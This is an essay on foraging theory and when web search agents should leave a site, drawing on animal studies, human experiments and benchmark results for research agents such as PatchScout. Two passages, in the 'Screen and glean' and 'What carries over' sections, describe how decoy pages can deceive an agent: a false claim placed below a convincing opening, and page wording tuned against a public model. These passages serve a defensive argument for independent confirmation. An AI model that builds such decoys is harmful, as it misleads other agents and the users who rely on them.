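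A forager can also adjust how long it searches a patch according to what it finds there. *Bayesian foraging with only two patch types* (Olsson, 2006) modelled an environment in which half the patches held one item and half held 29. The best forager left after searching about 11% of a patch if it had found nothing, and after about 22% if it had found one item. A second item proved that the patch was rich. Under this rule, the forager left about 3% of the rich patches without taking anything, and it took the single item from about 11% of the poor ones.

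Kilpatrick and colleagues found that when patches hold few items, even an ideal forager that can't see whether a patch is rich or poor stays longer in poor patches, and leaves rich ones sooner, than one that can. An animal or agent that overharvests may therefore still be following a sound rule, because it needed the extra time to find out that the patch was poor.

An agent should also act on the probability that a site is good instead of labelling it "good" after one useful page. Kilpatrick and El Hady tested the effect of this mistake by making a simulated forager treat its best guess as certain. Doing so for the rate at which patches run out lowered its intake by 0.3 percentage points of the maximum, and doing so for the type of patch as well lowered it by another 8.8 points. The rate of depletion was the same everywhere, so errors about it shrank with experience. But the forager had to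 guess the type afresh in every patch, and each wrong guess reduced its intake immediately.

### Simpler rules

An agent can also avoid estimating probabilities by leaving after a fixed number of pages, a fixed number of finds, or a fixed number of pages since its last find. The best rule depends on how finds are spread across sites, because that determines what the agent can infer from a find about the rest of the site.

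Olsson and Brown give a formula for the number of items a forager should expect to remain in a patch:

items left = [n(s² − N) + N²] / [s²(e^(At) − 1) + N]

N is the average number of items in a patch, s² the variance (how much that number differs between patches), n the number found so far, t the time spent and A the speed of search. Suppose that sites hold six useful facts on average, and that an agent has read five pages at the same speed as before (A = 0.1). The expected number of facts left is then:

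| How the facts are spread | Variance | Left if it found none | Left if it found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: sites hold similar numbers | 2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| At random | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Clumped: most sites hold few, some hold dozens | 78 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

When sites hold similar numbers of facts, each find means that fewer are left, so the agent should count its finds and leave when it has enough. This rule might suit product pages that share a template. When facts are spread at random, a find gives no information about the rest of the site, so the best rule is to read a fixed number of pages. When facts are clumped, a find triples the estimate of what is left, so the agent should stay longer. Leaving after a set number of pages without a find does this automatically, because each find restarts the count.

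Kilpatrick and El Hady compared leaving a patch after a fixed number of finds with leaving after a fixed time without a find. In their simulation, half the patches were richer than average and half were poorer by the same proportion. They compared each rule's intake with that of a forager that knew every patch's type on arrival. The best fixed number of finds achieved 99.9% of that forager's intake when all patches were the same, but this fell to 27% as the patches became more different. The best time limit stayed near 89% throughout, and became the better rule once the rich patches were about 24% above average.

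Leaving after a fixed number of finds fails because a poor patch may contain fewer than that number, and the forager keeps waiting for the rest. An agent told to collect five facts from each site would have the same problem on a site with only two. The web seems much more varied than the level at which the rules perform equally well, since many sites have nothing on a given question and a few have a great deal. Leaving after a set number of pages without a find is therefore the safest simple rule for general searching. It is not quite the best possible rule in a clumped environment, but Green reports that it does quite well there.

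It can also be improved with little effort. Kilpatrick and El Hady worked out the best rule that uses only the number of finds and the time since the last one. In an environment with two kinds of patch, the forager at first leaves after a short gap without a find. Once it has found more than a poor patch could hold, it waits about ten times as long before leaving. This rule reached 95.3% of the intake of a forager that knew each patch's type, and a full Bayesian forager did about equally well (95–96%).

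A simple rule is much less effective if the forager has to find the right setting by trial and error. Foragers that learned from their intake alone reached only 74–80%. The Bayesian forager avoided this problem, but it beat the best fixed-gap or fixed-count rule only while its estimate of how fast patches ran out was no more than 22% too low or 47% too high. When it overestimated this rate, it left early and lost a little. When it greatly underestimated the rate, it waited for more finds than a patch contained, so it never met its condition for leaving and its intake collapsed. Even a Bayesian agent therefore needs a fixed limit on how long it will stay.

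### Searching for one decisive fact

Some tasks depend on a single fact, such as the year a law took effect. Each page yields no gain until the agent finds that fact, and then the search is over. Kilpatrick and colleagues note that the theorem's rule for leaving does not apply to patches with one item or none, because a rate of gain cannot describe them.

If the agent needs one fact from each of many sites, it can still maximise the rate at which it finds them across the sites. The list of colleges with autism programmes is an example, since each university either has a programme or doesn't. Suppose that 40% do, that each page has a 25% chance of revealing the programme if there is one, and that changing site takes as long as reading three pages. The agent should leave as soon as it finds a programme, and otherwise after five pages, though four would be almost as good. On these figures, the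 agent that had read three pages of a disability-services site without finding anything should open a fourth.

The problem is different when a user wants to know about one particular university. A programme somewhere else is no use to this user, so the agent has no average rate to compare the site with. It faces what mathematicians call a stopping problem, in which it must decide after each failure whether the chance of success still justifies more effort.

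Unlike a declining yield, the chance of success can rise as an agent searches a site without finding what it needs. Suppose a site has 20 pages, and there is an even chance that one of them contains the fact, with each page equally likely to be the one. The first page has a 1 in 40 chance of containing it. After ten failures, the chance that the site has the fact has fallen from a half to a third, but only ten pages remain, so the next page has a 1 in 30 chance. The agent therefore has more reason to read the next page than it had to read the first, even though the site is now less likely to have the fact.

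In this case, the site is worth reading to the end if it was worth starting. Reading until the fact turns up or the pages run out takes about 15 pages on average and succeeds half the time, or roughly 30 pages per success. After ten pages without the fact, that figure has fallen to about 25, so an agent that left because those pages had yielded nothing would be giving up when its prospects had improved.

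An agent usually opens the most promising pages first, so the chance that the next page has the answer tends to fall as it reads. It should leave when another site offers a better chance for the same effort, and end the search when no site offers a chance worth the effort. Both decisions depend on how much the answer matters to the user. If the answer is worth the effort of opening 50 pages, a 1 in 40 chance justifies opening another. If it is worth only ten, the agent needs a chance of better than 1 in 10 per page, unless a failed page would also help it decide where to look next.

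## What animals and people do when a patch runs out or deceives them

When a patch runs low, animals and people usually respond in the direction the marginal value theorem predicts. For example, they stay longer if the next patch is hard to reach. But they tend to stay longer than the theorem prescribes, which biologists call overharvesting. If the patch isn't deceptive, this wastes some effort. Deception can do more harm, because it sends a forager to the wrong place and may keep it from noticing the mistake.

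### How well the theorem predicts behaviour

*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) collects 26 studies that compared how long animals stayed in a patch with the time the theorem predicted. The animals matched the prediction in three studies. They mostly stayed too long in 19, mostly left too early in two, and made both errors about equally often in two. Random imprecision would produce errors in both directions, so Nonacs concludes that the theorem leaves out something important.

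The size of the error varied widely between studies:

| Animal | Patches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starlings | Equal patches, varying travel times | 11 of 12 birds stayed as long as predicted |
| Guinea pigs | Two patches, one better than the other | Matched the prediction in 12 trials, stayed too long in 6 |
| Bluegill sunfish | Four equal patches in a pond | Stayed 4–157% too long on average |
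| Great tits | Rich and poor patches | Left rich patches too early and poor ones too late |
| Blue jays | Patches with one item or none | Stayed too long in empty patches |
| Dung flies | A mate counted as a patch | Left 14% too early |

Nonacs did not recheck the calculations in these studies, and individual animals often differed a lot. The survey is therefore better evidence that animals overstay than of how long they overstay.

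Overharvesting is not universal. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, rats stayed too long when switching patches was quick, but left too early when it was slow. They stayed longer as switching took longer, but not by enough. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* reports overharvesting in some people but not in gerbils. The researchers had told the people that trying to find everything would lower their total.

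People sometimes forage almost exactly as the theorem predicts. *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* describes computer experiments in which people picked berries and left each patch when its yield had fallen to the average. In *Research on re-searching*, Hong and Wolfe (2024) quote Pierce and Ollason's 1987 claim that "optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time" and call it rash. They defend the theorem for tasks like berry picking, where finds come almost continuously and conditions stay the same. Most web searches don't have these features.

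Overharvesting can also be cheap. Lima's woodpeckers searched too many holes in empty trees, yet they came close to the best possible intake.

### Why foragers stay too long

One explanation for staying too long is that foragers underestimate what they could get elsewhere. If a forager thinks the average yield is lower than it is, it will wait too long for its current yield to fall to that level. Estimates of the average respond to recent luck. In *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, people's willingness to accept an offer depended partly on the offer they had seen just before it. Similarly, a web agent that judged the whole web by its last few sites would stay too long on the next site after a run of bad ones.

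The blue jays are evidence against this explanation. They stayed in empty patches even longer when researchers fed them before the test, though a bird that has just eaten well has no obvious reason to think that food is scarce.

Foragers may also stay because they are still learning what their environment is like. Harhen and Bornstein (2022), in *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity*, had people dig for gems on a series of planets. Each dig yielded less than the one before, and travelling to a new planet took time. There were rich, neutral and poor planets, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. In the model that Harhen and Bornstein propose, a forager compares the value of staying with the value of leaving:

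V(stay) = last reward × expected decay

V(leave) = γ × average reward rate × time for one dig

The factor γ discounts the average, and it changes with the forager's uncertainty about the environment. Suppose the last dig produced ten gems and the forager expects 80% as many, or eight, from the next. Its average, including travel, is nine gems in the time one dig takes. A forager that fully trusts this average (γ = 1) should leave. An unsure forager with γ = 0.8 values leaving at only 7.2 gems, so it stays.

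The results fit this account fairly well. The 116 participants in the analysis overharvested on average, but less in the last two of the five rounds than in the first two. They stayed too long on poor and neutral planets, much as Kilpatrick and colleagues' ideal forager did in poor patches, but stayed close to the optimal time on rich ones. The model predicted people's choices better than two simpler learning models did. However, Harhen and Bornstein excluded 82 of their 198 recruits, some for unusually long or short average stays, so the study can't explain the most extreme overstayers.

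Impatience may also explain why foragers stay too long in a patch. The next find in the current patch usually comes sooner than the first find in a new one, since the forager has to travel to the new patch. The experiments in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* support this explanation. A single model, in which rewards lose value most steeply over the first moments of delay, accounted for both how long rats stayed in patches and how they chose between small early rewards and larger later ones. But an impatient animal should overstay most when travel is slow, and it was when travel was slow that some rats left too early.

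Nonacs's own explanation is that leaving can be dangerous. In a simulation, an animal's chance of meeting a predator was 10% in its first period in a patch and fell to about 4.5% by the fifth and under 2% by the tenth, because a patch where nothing has attacked yet probably has no predator in it. Each move between patches also carried a 5% risk of death. The simulated animals could tell how good a patch was, so they did not need extra time to assess it, but their best strategy was still to stay longer than the theorem prescribes.

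These explanations could all be partly right, and different animals may overstay for different reasons. An agent faces no predators when it moves between websites, so it doesn't need an animal's caution about moving. But it does have to learn what an unfamiliar topic is like, so it may be right to stay a little longer on the first few sites it visits than on later ones.

### What makes people switch

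In *Fishing for the Right Words*, Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) tested which cues make people leave a patch when they are searching their own memory. Sixty German speakers each saw a sequence of nine letters and typed nouns of four or more letters made from it. Each correct word earned €0.20. They could move on to a new sequence whenever they liked, but had to wait 25 seconds for it and could not go back. The session ended after an hour or 26 sequences, and the researchers analysed what people did after the first 20 minutes.

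A typical visit to a sequence lasted 138 seconds and produced four words. People usually left about 38 seconds after finding their last word, which was too late. If they had left every sequence after 70% of the time they spent on it, they would have found words about 10% faster overall, and 50 of the 60 people would have done better.

The main trigger for switching was the time since the last word. People were 2.5 times as likely to switch 30 seconds after finding a word as five seconds after. The wait before that word had a smaller effect, making them 1.25 times as likely to switch if it had lasted 30 seconds instead of five.

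However, they did not use a fixed cut-off. In about half of the sequences, people gave up after a shorter wait than one they had already sat through to find an earlier word. They also tended to wait longer when waiting was less useful. Near the middle of the session, everyone saw the same hard sequence followed by the same easier one, and 44 of the 60 waited longer after their last find on the hard one. Wilke and colleagues suggest that people rely partly on what they expected, so when finds dry up early, they don't quite believe it and keep looking.

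People also learned to judge a sequence by its letters, since sequences with common letters contained more words. After 20 minutes, how common the letters were made almost no difference to how readily people left. After 50 minutes, they were 2.6 times as likely to leave a sequence with rarer letters as one with more common letters, even if they had been equally successful on both. Within an hour, they had learned to use the letters as information scent, although the researchers had designed the sequences to look equally easy.

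They barely adapted to how much the sequences varied in difficulty. Half the participants saw only sequences of medium difficulty, and the other half saw a mixture of easy and hard ones. Finding a word should have prolonged the visit more in the mixed set, because it suggested that the sequence was easy. But each word delayed switching by about 13 seconds, with no reliable difference between the groups. The only sign of adaptation was that people with the mixed set became slightly less likely to leave as they found more words in a sequence.

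One possible reason is that the letters made the sequences predictable in both groups, which would reduce the need for different rules. But the researchers had found the same lack of adaptation in an earlier computer game, in which people fished in a series of identical-looking ponds. The researchers controlled exactly how many fish each pond contained. People behaved much the same however the fish were spread across the ponds, even though the best rule changed dramatically.

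Wilke and colleagues offer two explanations that could apply to both experiments. A forager has to visit many patches before it can tell how much they vary, so in an unfamiliar setting it may do best with a rule that works reasonably well everywhere. Kilpatrick and El Hady support this with their finding that longer stays do not help a forager learn the mix of patches. People may also have a general habit of preferring whatever has recently produced rewards fastest. That habit works for choosing between two options that never run out, but it is less suited to a patch that gets worse with every find.

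Time already spent also had an odd effect in the fishing game. In 20% of ponds, people left within four seconds of catching a fish, especially after a long wait. They may have decided during the wait to leave but been reluctant to go without a fish. Staying could not recover the time they had waited, so they would have done better to leave as soon as they decided to.

Experienced foragers use much the same cues outdoors. Schakowski and colleagues (2026) followed 74 ice fishers through ten competitions on Finnish lakes, using GPS watches and cameras. According to Science of Intelligence's *What ice-fishing competitions reveal about human decision-making*, the fishers became more likely to leave a hole the longer they went without a catch, and a first catch made them stay longer. They also left sooner on lakes with more fish, which makes sense because good new spots were easier to find there.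 People seem to adjust more easily to how rich their surroundings are than to how unevenly the finds are spread.

This limitation may not matter much for web searches, because facts on the web are clumped and a rule based on the time since the last find suits that pattern. An agent could sensibly use the same rule as people, provided it gave up somewhat sooner than they do.

### Screen and glean

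On a single web page, time has a different effect. Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, analysed two weeks of records that users of a browser plug-in had agreed to share. They kept the 205,873 pages with at least 10,000 recorded visits. They treated leaving a page like the failure of a machine part, and asked whether visitors became more or less likely to leave the longer they stayed.

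Engineers often describe such risks with the Weibull distribution. Applied to a web page, it gives the rate at which visitors leave after x seconds, among those who are still there:

h(x) = (k / λ) × (x / λ)^(k − 1)

λ sets the timescale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is greater than 1, visitors become more likely to leave as time passes, as one might expect if they were using up the page. If k is less than 1, they become less likely to leave. Liu, White and Dumais found that k was below 1 on 98.5% of the pages.

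Pages about education had a median k of 0.65. With that value and a timescale of 70 seconds, about 25% of visitors leave in the first ten seconds, but only 9% of those still there after a minute leave in the next ten seconds. The leaving rate fell more slowly on pages about more entertaining subjects, such as vehicles, which had a median k of 0.80.

Liu, White and Dumais infer from this a behaviour they call "screen-and-glean". Visitors first skim a page to decide whether it is worth reading. Most who reject it do so quickly, while those who find it worthwhile stay to collect what they need.

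The leaving rate could fall even if no individual visitor becomes more committed with time. Suppose half the visitors to a page have a 10% chance of leaving each second, the other half have a 1% chance, and these chances never change. The overall rate starts at 5.5% per second but falls to about 1.5% after 30 seconds, because nearly all the visitors in the first group have left. Wilke and colleagues saw a similar decline in their anagram task and warned that similar differences could have caused it.

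On either reading, visitors who stay past their first screening of a decoy can be expected to stay longer from then on than new arrivals would. If visitors grow more committed, most of their resistance is already gone. If they only differ from one another, those who remain are the ones the opening convinced. Someone building a decoy should therefore put most of the effort into the title and the first few lines, and can leave the false claim until further down. Liu, White and Dumais measured how long people stayed, not what they believed, so their study does not show that longer visits make people more credulous. It also covered only popular pages, whereas many decoys are probably obscure.

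An agent usually receives a page's text in one piece, so it doesn't skim for ten seconds. But it could do something similar across a site, by judging the first page carefully and then accepting the next ten because the first was good. It can avoid this by judging each important claim separately, however good the site has looked.

### Ecological traps

The marginal value theorem does not model deception, so biologists study false cues separately, as ecological traps. An ecological trap is a habitat that animals prefer even though they would survive or breed better in another one nearby. Traps typically arise when people change a landscape faster than animals can adapt, so a cue that used to indicate good habitat no longer does.

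Some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings because they look for the polarised light that water reflects. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, artificial surfaces can reflect this light more strongly than streams do. The insects are more attracted to these surfaces than to water, and the eggs they lay there die. Similarly, a link stuffed with the right keywords can have a stronger scent than one that describes its page accurately.

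Some traps do less obvious damage. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* gives the example of red-backed shrikes in north-west Europe, which prefer open areas created by farming but breed less successfully there than in nearby forest. A shrike in a field can find food and raise some young, but it gets no sign that it would have raised more in the forest. An agent that takes a mediocre answer from a convenient site likewise gets no sign that a better one was available elsewhere.

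Animals depend on cues like these because they often have to choose before they can measure what matters. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that migratory birds have little time to pick a breeding site, so they judge it by indirect signs such as the vegetation. A sign is useful only if the bird can read it on arrival and it predicts later conditions. In a trap, the bird can still read the sign, but the sign no longer predicts those conditions.

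To detect a trap, researchers have to measure preference and success separately. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, did this with 400 nest boxes in southern Québec over ten years. They identified which surroundings led swallows to choose a box, then examined how those features related to breeding success. They could not have distinguished a good site from a trap using the birds' choices alone. An agent's records have the same limitation if they show only which sites it opened and cited. The agent also needs to know which claims from those sites turned out to be true.

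Animals can sometimes learn to escape a trap. A bird may move the next year if its nest fails and return if it succeeds. But as *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out, some traps leave no chance to learn because an animal meets the choice only once in its life. An insect that dies on a road, for example, can't learn to avoid roads. Similarly, an agent may have no chance to learn from a wrong answer if the user acts on it and never reports back.

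### Flowers without nectar

Flowers without nectar are closer to a decoy page, because the deception benefits the plant. Roughly a third of orchid species get insects to pollinate them without giving them food or any other reward, many by looking like flowers that have nectar.

Unlike the shrike, the bee finds out immediately. It typically tries only a few flowers on the plant before leaving, and it often flies farther to the next plant than it would after finding nectar. Both responses make sense if empty flowers grow near one another. When researchers add sugar solution to the flowers, bees tend to stay longer and try more of them, so they are evidently responding to the missing nectar. With experience, they also learn to avoid flowers that look like the empty ones.

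The orchid can still be pollinated despite this behavior, because it only needs the bee to visit once and then make the same mistake on another plant of the same species. A quick departure may even help the orchid by reducing the amount of pollen that the bee carries between flowers on one plant. Leaving promptly limits how much the bee loses to each deception, but does not prevent the deception.

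A decoy page that contains a false answer also needs only one visit to succeed, because the agent may accept the answer and leave. A rule for when to leave can't protect an agent that believes it has already found what it was looking for.

### What carries over to a web agent

An agent can keep better records than a bird or a person. Wilke and colleagues made their participants put away their watches and phones, so they had to judge by feel how long they had been searching. An agent can log every page it opens, what each one added, and how many pages it has read since its last useful find. If its program uses this log, the agent can more easily avoid misjudging its surroundings and staying too long.

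Animals and people mostly err by staying too long, so the usual correction for people is to leave a little sooner. That correction does not suit every agent, because agents err in both directions, as the smaller and larger agents in Roh and Han's tests did. Anyone who builds an agent has to find out which error it makes before correcting it.

An agent's main advantage over a swallow is that it can check a cue before committing itself. The swallow has to spend a season in a nest box to find out how well it will breed there. An agent that reads a surprising claim can first look for it on an independent site, usually with only a few more calls. This check gives it something like the immediate feedback a bee gets from an empty flower. Without the check, the agent gets no such feedback, because a false sentence looks the same as a true one until something contradicts it.

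Orchids can change their disguises only over generations. Some nectarless species grow in two colours, and one proposed explanation is that bees learn to avoid the more common colour and then try the rarer one. But a web agent may face a much faster opponent, because the owner of a decoy site can change its wording, name and address in an afternoon. If the agent runs on a publicly available model, the owner can also test many versions of a page on that model and publish the one that works best.

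An agent can't protect itself just by remembering what earlier decoys looked like, as a bee remembers a colour, because the next one may look different and may be designed to pass the agent's usual checks. Confirmation from a source the deceiver doesn't control is harder to fake, because changing the decoy doesn't change that source.

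## Building a leaving rule into an agent

Long web searches often fail even when every source is honest. Some agents keep searching long after they stop finding anything new, and others answer before they have enough evidence. A leaving rule can correct these errors, but its designer has to define what counts as a gain and what yield is too low. The designer also has to choose whether the model decides when to leave or the harness does (the ordinary program that runs the model and its tools).

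### How long searches fail

Most of the measurements come from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions with short but hard-to-find answers, and from variants of it. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant with 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question, so the researchers could check whether each search found new evidence. They counted a search and the page visits that followed it as one step. Depending on the agent, 77.5–93.6% of steps added no new evidence, and a typical run had two or three that did.

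The useful steps came early. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9–2.9 times as long as those that ended in a right one, and most of the extra length came after the last new piece of evidence. More searching did not go with better answers either. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent (74.1%), made a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate (38.0%), made 33. gpt-oss-120b also repeated queries most often, with 5.0% of them almost identical to the one before.

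A step limit alone is not enough. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 steps would preserve 86–92% of each agent's correct answers. That is an upper estimate, because it assumes that an agent cut off after finding a key document would still have answered correctly. A limit also doesn't help in the 48–64% of wrong runs in which the agent never found a document that contained the answer. The researchers consider it rational that these agents kept going, since they still lacked the answer. They needed to keep searching, but leave the patch and try a different kind of query.

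Changing direction frequently isn't a reliable remedy either. On one question, Kimi K2.6 tried 54 new angles in 90 searches and never settled on one, while GLM 5.1 identified one person mentioned in the clues and found the answer in 37 searches. But on a question about Idaho, GLM 5.1 stuck to a misreading and named a Himalayan bird, while Kimi K2.6 tried one American state after another and answered correctly.

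Other studies trace many failures to poor queries. According to *QREF* (2026), 47% of the query batches sent by WebSailor, a trained search agent, had at least one fault, such as vagueness or near-repetition. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the stage before the agent found a reliable direction.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,243 failed search runs by eight agents and marks the first decisive mistake in each. The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after that mistake, or 45.4% of all their calls. The mistake was a failure to look in the right place in only 22.8% of the runs. More often, the agent mishandled what it had found, for example by settling on a candidate that fitted only some of the clues.

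Liu, Mao and colleagues found that missing evidence accounted for most of the errors of five of their six agents. This does not necessarily contradict Liang and colleagues' result, because the two studies classified errors differently. If an agent fixes on the wrong candidate and therefore never finds the right document, Liu, Mao and colleagues count the error as missing evidence, while Liang and colleagues count it as a mistake about candidates. Liang and colleagues also kept only the runs in which they could identify the mistake from the record.

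Liang and colleagues then tested whether a failed search could recover. When Kimi K2.6 restarted from the beginning, it corrected 9.4% of its failed runs. When it resumed from the point of the mistake with a general reminder to reconsider its approach, it corrected 5.6%. Specific advice on how to repair the search raised this to 17.4%, but the model that wrote the advice knew the run had failed, and an agent in the middle of a search wouldn't know that. They suggest that having the earlier transcript makes a resumed agent more likely to stick to its flawed reasoning. An agent that leaves a patch may therefore need to drop most of what it read there, keeping only its confirmed findings and a note of what failed.

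Other agents search too little. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini failed mainly by stopping too early and by skimming. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test called SeekBench in which, in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence.

### PatchScout's rules for leaving

The PatchScout system collects pages on a theme instead of answering a single question. West and Dragut divided the work among three agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. The Scout writes a search query. The top ten results and the pages reachable from them by links form a patch. The Forager scores the patch's links from 0 to 1 by how likely each is to lead to a relevant page, and the system opens the highest-scoring one. The Critic reads the page's title and first 600 characters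 and judges whether it is relevant. The system then either stays in the patch or has the Scout write a new query using the results of its recent ones.

The decision to leave can depend on either of two measures:

past yield = relevant pages found in the patch / pages read in the patch

predicted yield = average score of the ten best unopened links

The system leaves when the chosen measure falls below a baseline. The baseline can be a fixed number, the mean yield of all earlier patches, or a moving average that gives recent patches more weight:

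new baseline = 0.7 × old baseline + 0.3 × yield of the patch just left

The 0.3 is the smoothing rate, which West and Dragut chose after trying 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

Suppose 6 of the 40 pages read in a patch were relevant, the ten best unopened links score 0.3 on average, and the baseline is 0.2. The past yield is 0.15, below the baseline, so a system that uses past yield should leave. One that uses predicted yield should stay, because the remaining links look better than the pages it has read.

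The marginal value theorem compares a patch's current yield with the average for the environment. Past yield instead covers the whole visit, so it falls slowly once a patch runs out. If the first 20 pages are relevant and the rest are useless, past yield doesn't drop below 0.2 until the agent has read more than 100 pages. Predicted yield is closer to current yield, but its accuracy depends on the Forager's guesses.

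### What PatchScout found

West and Dragut tested the rules on the live web with 10,000 pages per run. The four topics were four-year universities in the United States (1,928), job pages of the Fortune 500 companies, accredited law schools (197) and autism support programmes (133 known). For comparison, they ran ACHE, a crawler that only follows links, and two commercial research agents, which had no page limit and ran until they produced a report. They also ran versions of PatchScout that never left the first patch or left every patch after 50 pages. The table gives the percentage of known targets that each system found.

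| System | Universities | Fortune 500 | Law schools | Autism programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACHE crawler | 3.6 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 1.8 | 3.0 | 93.4 | 9.8 |
| Claude Deep Research | 1.1 | 15.0 | 91.9 | 17.3 |
| PatchScout, never leaving | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Leaving after 50 pages | 16.1 | 18.4 | 72.6 | 30.8 |
| Past yield, fixed threshold | 14.8 | 23.8 | 85.3 | 39.1 |
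| Past yield, mean | 2.4 | 17.0 | 72.6 | 31.6 |
| Past yield, moving average | 4.4 | 19.8 | 70.6 | 26.3 |
| Predicted yield, mean | 20.3 | 20.6 | 79.2 | 33.1 |
| Predicted yield, moving average | 15.5 | 24.6 | 86.8 | 35.3 |

The version that stayed in its first patch found almost nothing, and leaving every patch after 50 pages, regardless of quality, achieved most of the improvement. The best rule based on yield found 4 to 14 percentage points more of the targets than the 50-page rule. But the rules that compared past yield with an adaptive baseline did no better than the 50-page rule on most topics, and far worse on universities. West and Dragut ran each rule only once on each topic, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

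Both commercial agents beat every version of PatchScout on law schools. One accreditation directory lists nearly all the schools, so an agent that finds it has almost finished. PatchScout found the directory too, but put its roughly 200 links in a queue with all the others instead of copying them as a list. Before starting a long search, an agent should check whether someone has already made the list it needs.

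A fixed threshold on past yield performed best on autism programmes, the topic with the fewest targets. However, West and Dragut had used preliminary runs to choose a separate threshold for each topic, an advantage an agent would not have on a new topic. PatchScout also found 102 programme websites that were not on their list, so the coverage figures for this topic include only programmes that were already known.

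The Forager, which scores links, used about 80% of the 247 million tokens consumed in the PatchScout runs, and the Scout's new queries used less than 2%. A run using one of the adaptive or threshold rules took between 3.4 and 11 million tokens, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 million for Gemini, so PatchScout's wider coverage on three of the topics came partly from doing more work. When West and Dragut stopped PatchScout's runs at the number of tokens used by DeepResearcher, an open-source research agent, the best version still did better on every topic, though only slightly on autism programmes (18.8% against 17.3%).

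### A patch that never seemed to run out

On the universities topic, the rule that compared past yield with the mean kept PatchScout in one patch, centred on the University of Chicago's website, for 2,457 pages. The Critic judged 2,399 of the pages relevant, but they came from only 28 domains. The whole run found 2.4% of the universities, even though 73.1% of the pages it read counted as relevant.

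The mistake was in the definition of a gain. Any page on a university's website counted as relevant, so the thousandth page about Chicago was worth as much as the first page about a university not yet on the list. Under that definition, the rule worked as intended, because the patch had a yield of almost 98% and no other patch was likely to beat that. Applying the marginal value theorem would have led to the same decision, since the current yield never fell.

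If the system had counted new domains instead, the patch would have yielded about one gain per 88 pages, and a rule based on yield could have ended the visit early. Agents that answer questions similarly need to count ten pages that repeat one fact as one gain, and a page that only mentions the topic as none.

The Critic also judged pages rather generously. When West and Dragut had it regrade a sample of the pages it had judged relevant, using a finer scale, it found neither direct nor partial evidence for the theme in about a quarter of them. It could not confirm what a page said, so PatchScout counts unverified gains. That may be acceptable if a researcher will check the pages later, but an agent that passes facts straight to a user needs a stricter count.

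### A baseline that sinks towards zero

The adaptive baselines had a different problem with autism programmes. Many patches contained nothing relevant, and each one lowered the baseline, which soon fell close to zero. Even a very poor patch then looked good enough to stay in.

Suppose that the moving-average baseline is 0.2, or one relevant page in five, and that the next ten patches yield nothing. Each of them multiplies the baseline by 0.7:

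0.2 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.0056

In the eleventh patch, the agent finds one relevant page. Its past yield is now one divided by the number of pages it has read, which stays above the baseline until it has read 177 pages. A second relevant page would raise that limit to 354. When the agent leaves, it records a yield of about 0.0056 for the patch. This leaves the baseline unchanged, so the agent can stay just as long in the next patch where it finds a single relevant page.

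A minimum threshold prevents this. The agent compares the patch's yield with the baseline or the minimum, whichever is higher. The last column below uses a minimum of 0.05, or one relevant page in 20:

| Barren patches in a row | Baseline | Stay after one find | Stay with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 pages | 5 pages |
| 3 | 0.069 | 14 pages | 14 pages |
| 5 | 0.034 | 29 pages | 20 pages |
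| 10 | 0.0056 | 177 pages | 20 pages |

West and Dragut did not test an adaptive baseline with a minimum. But the fixed threshold may have done best on this topic because it also cannot fall.

A falling baseline is sometimes correct. If the whole web had little to offer on a topic, then by the theorem the agent should stay longer wherever it found something. But the moving average reacts too strongly to a short run of bad luck. With a smoothing rate of 0.3, the last two patches make up about half of the baseline. If one patch in ten is good, there is a 35% chance that the agent's next ten patches are all bad. If the good patches yield 0.2 and the rest nothing, the average over patches is 0.02, more than three times the baseline the agent would be using after that run.

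The formula also gives every patch the same weight, however short the visit. An agent that reads 100 pages of a good patch and then five pages in each of ten barren ones has spent only a third of its effort on the barren patches, but they bring the baseline close to zero. Dividing all the relevant pages found by all the pages read would work better, and is closer to the average in the theorem. If the good patch had 20 relevant pages among those 100, this average would be 20/150, or 0.13, and a single find in the next patch would keep the agent there for seven pages instead of 177. The agent would still need a minimum, because this average would also fall during a long enough barren stretch.

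Choosing the minimum requires some idea of what the topic can yield. PatchScout's switching rules found relevant pages 4–6% of the time on autism programmes, so a minimum of 0.05 would be about the average yield there, while on universities it would almost never make the agent leave. The agent also needs to stay in each patch for at least a few pages. Otherwise, a rule based on past yield would make it leave any patch whose first page was useless, because a yield of zero is below every baseline.

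A minimum is just as necessary with predicted yield. The Forager's instructions allow scores of up to 0.29 for links that are probably irrelevant. Ten such links averaging only 0.05 would keep the agent in a patch with a baseline of 0.0056, even if it had found nothing there. Predicted yield still worked better than past yield with either adaptive baseline on this topic, so the Forager presumably scored most bad links close to zero.

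### Telling an agent what it has left

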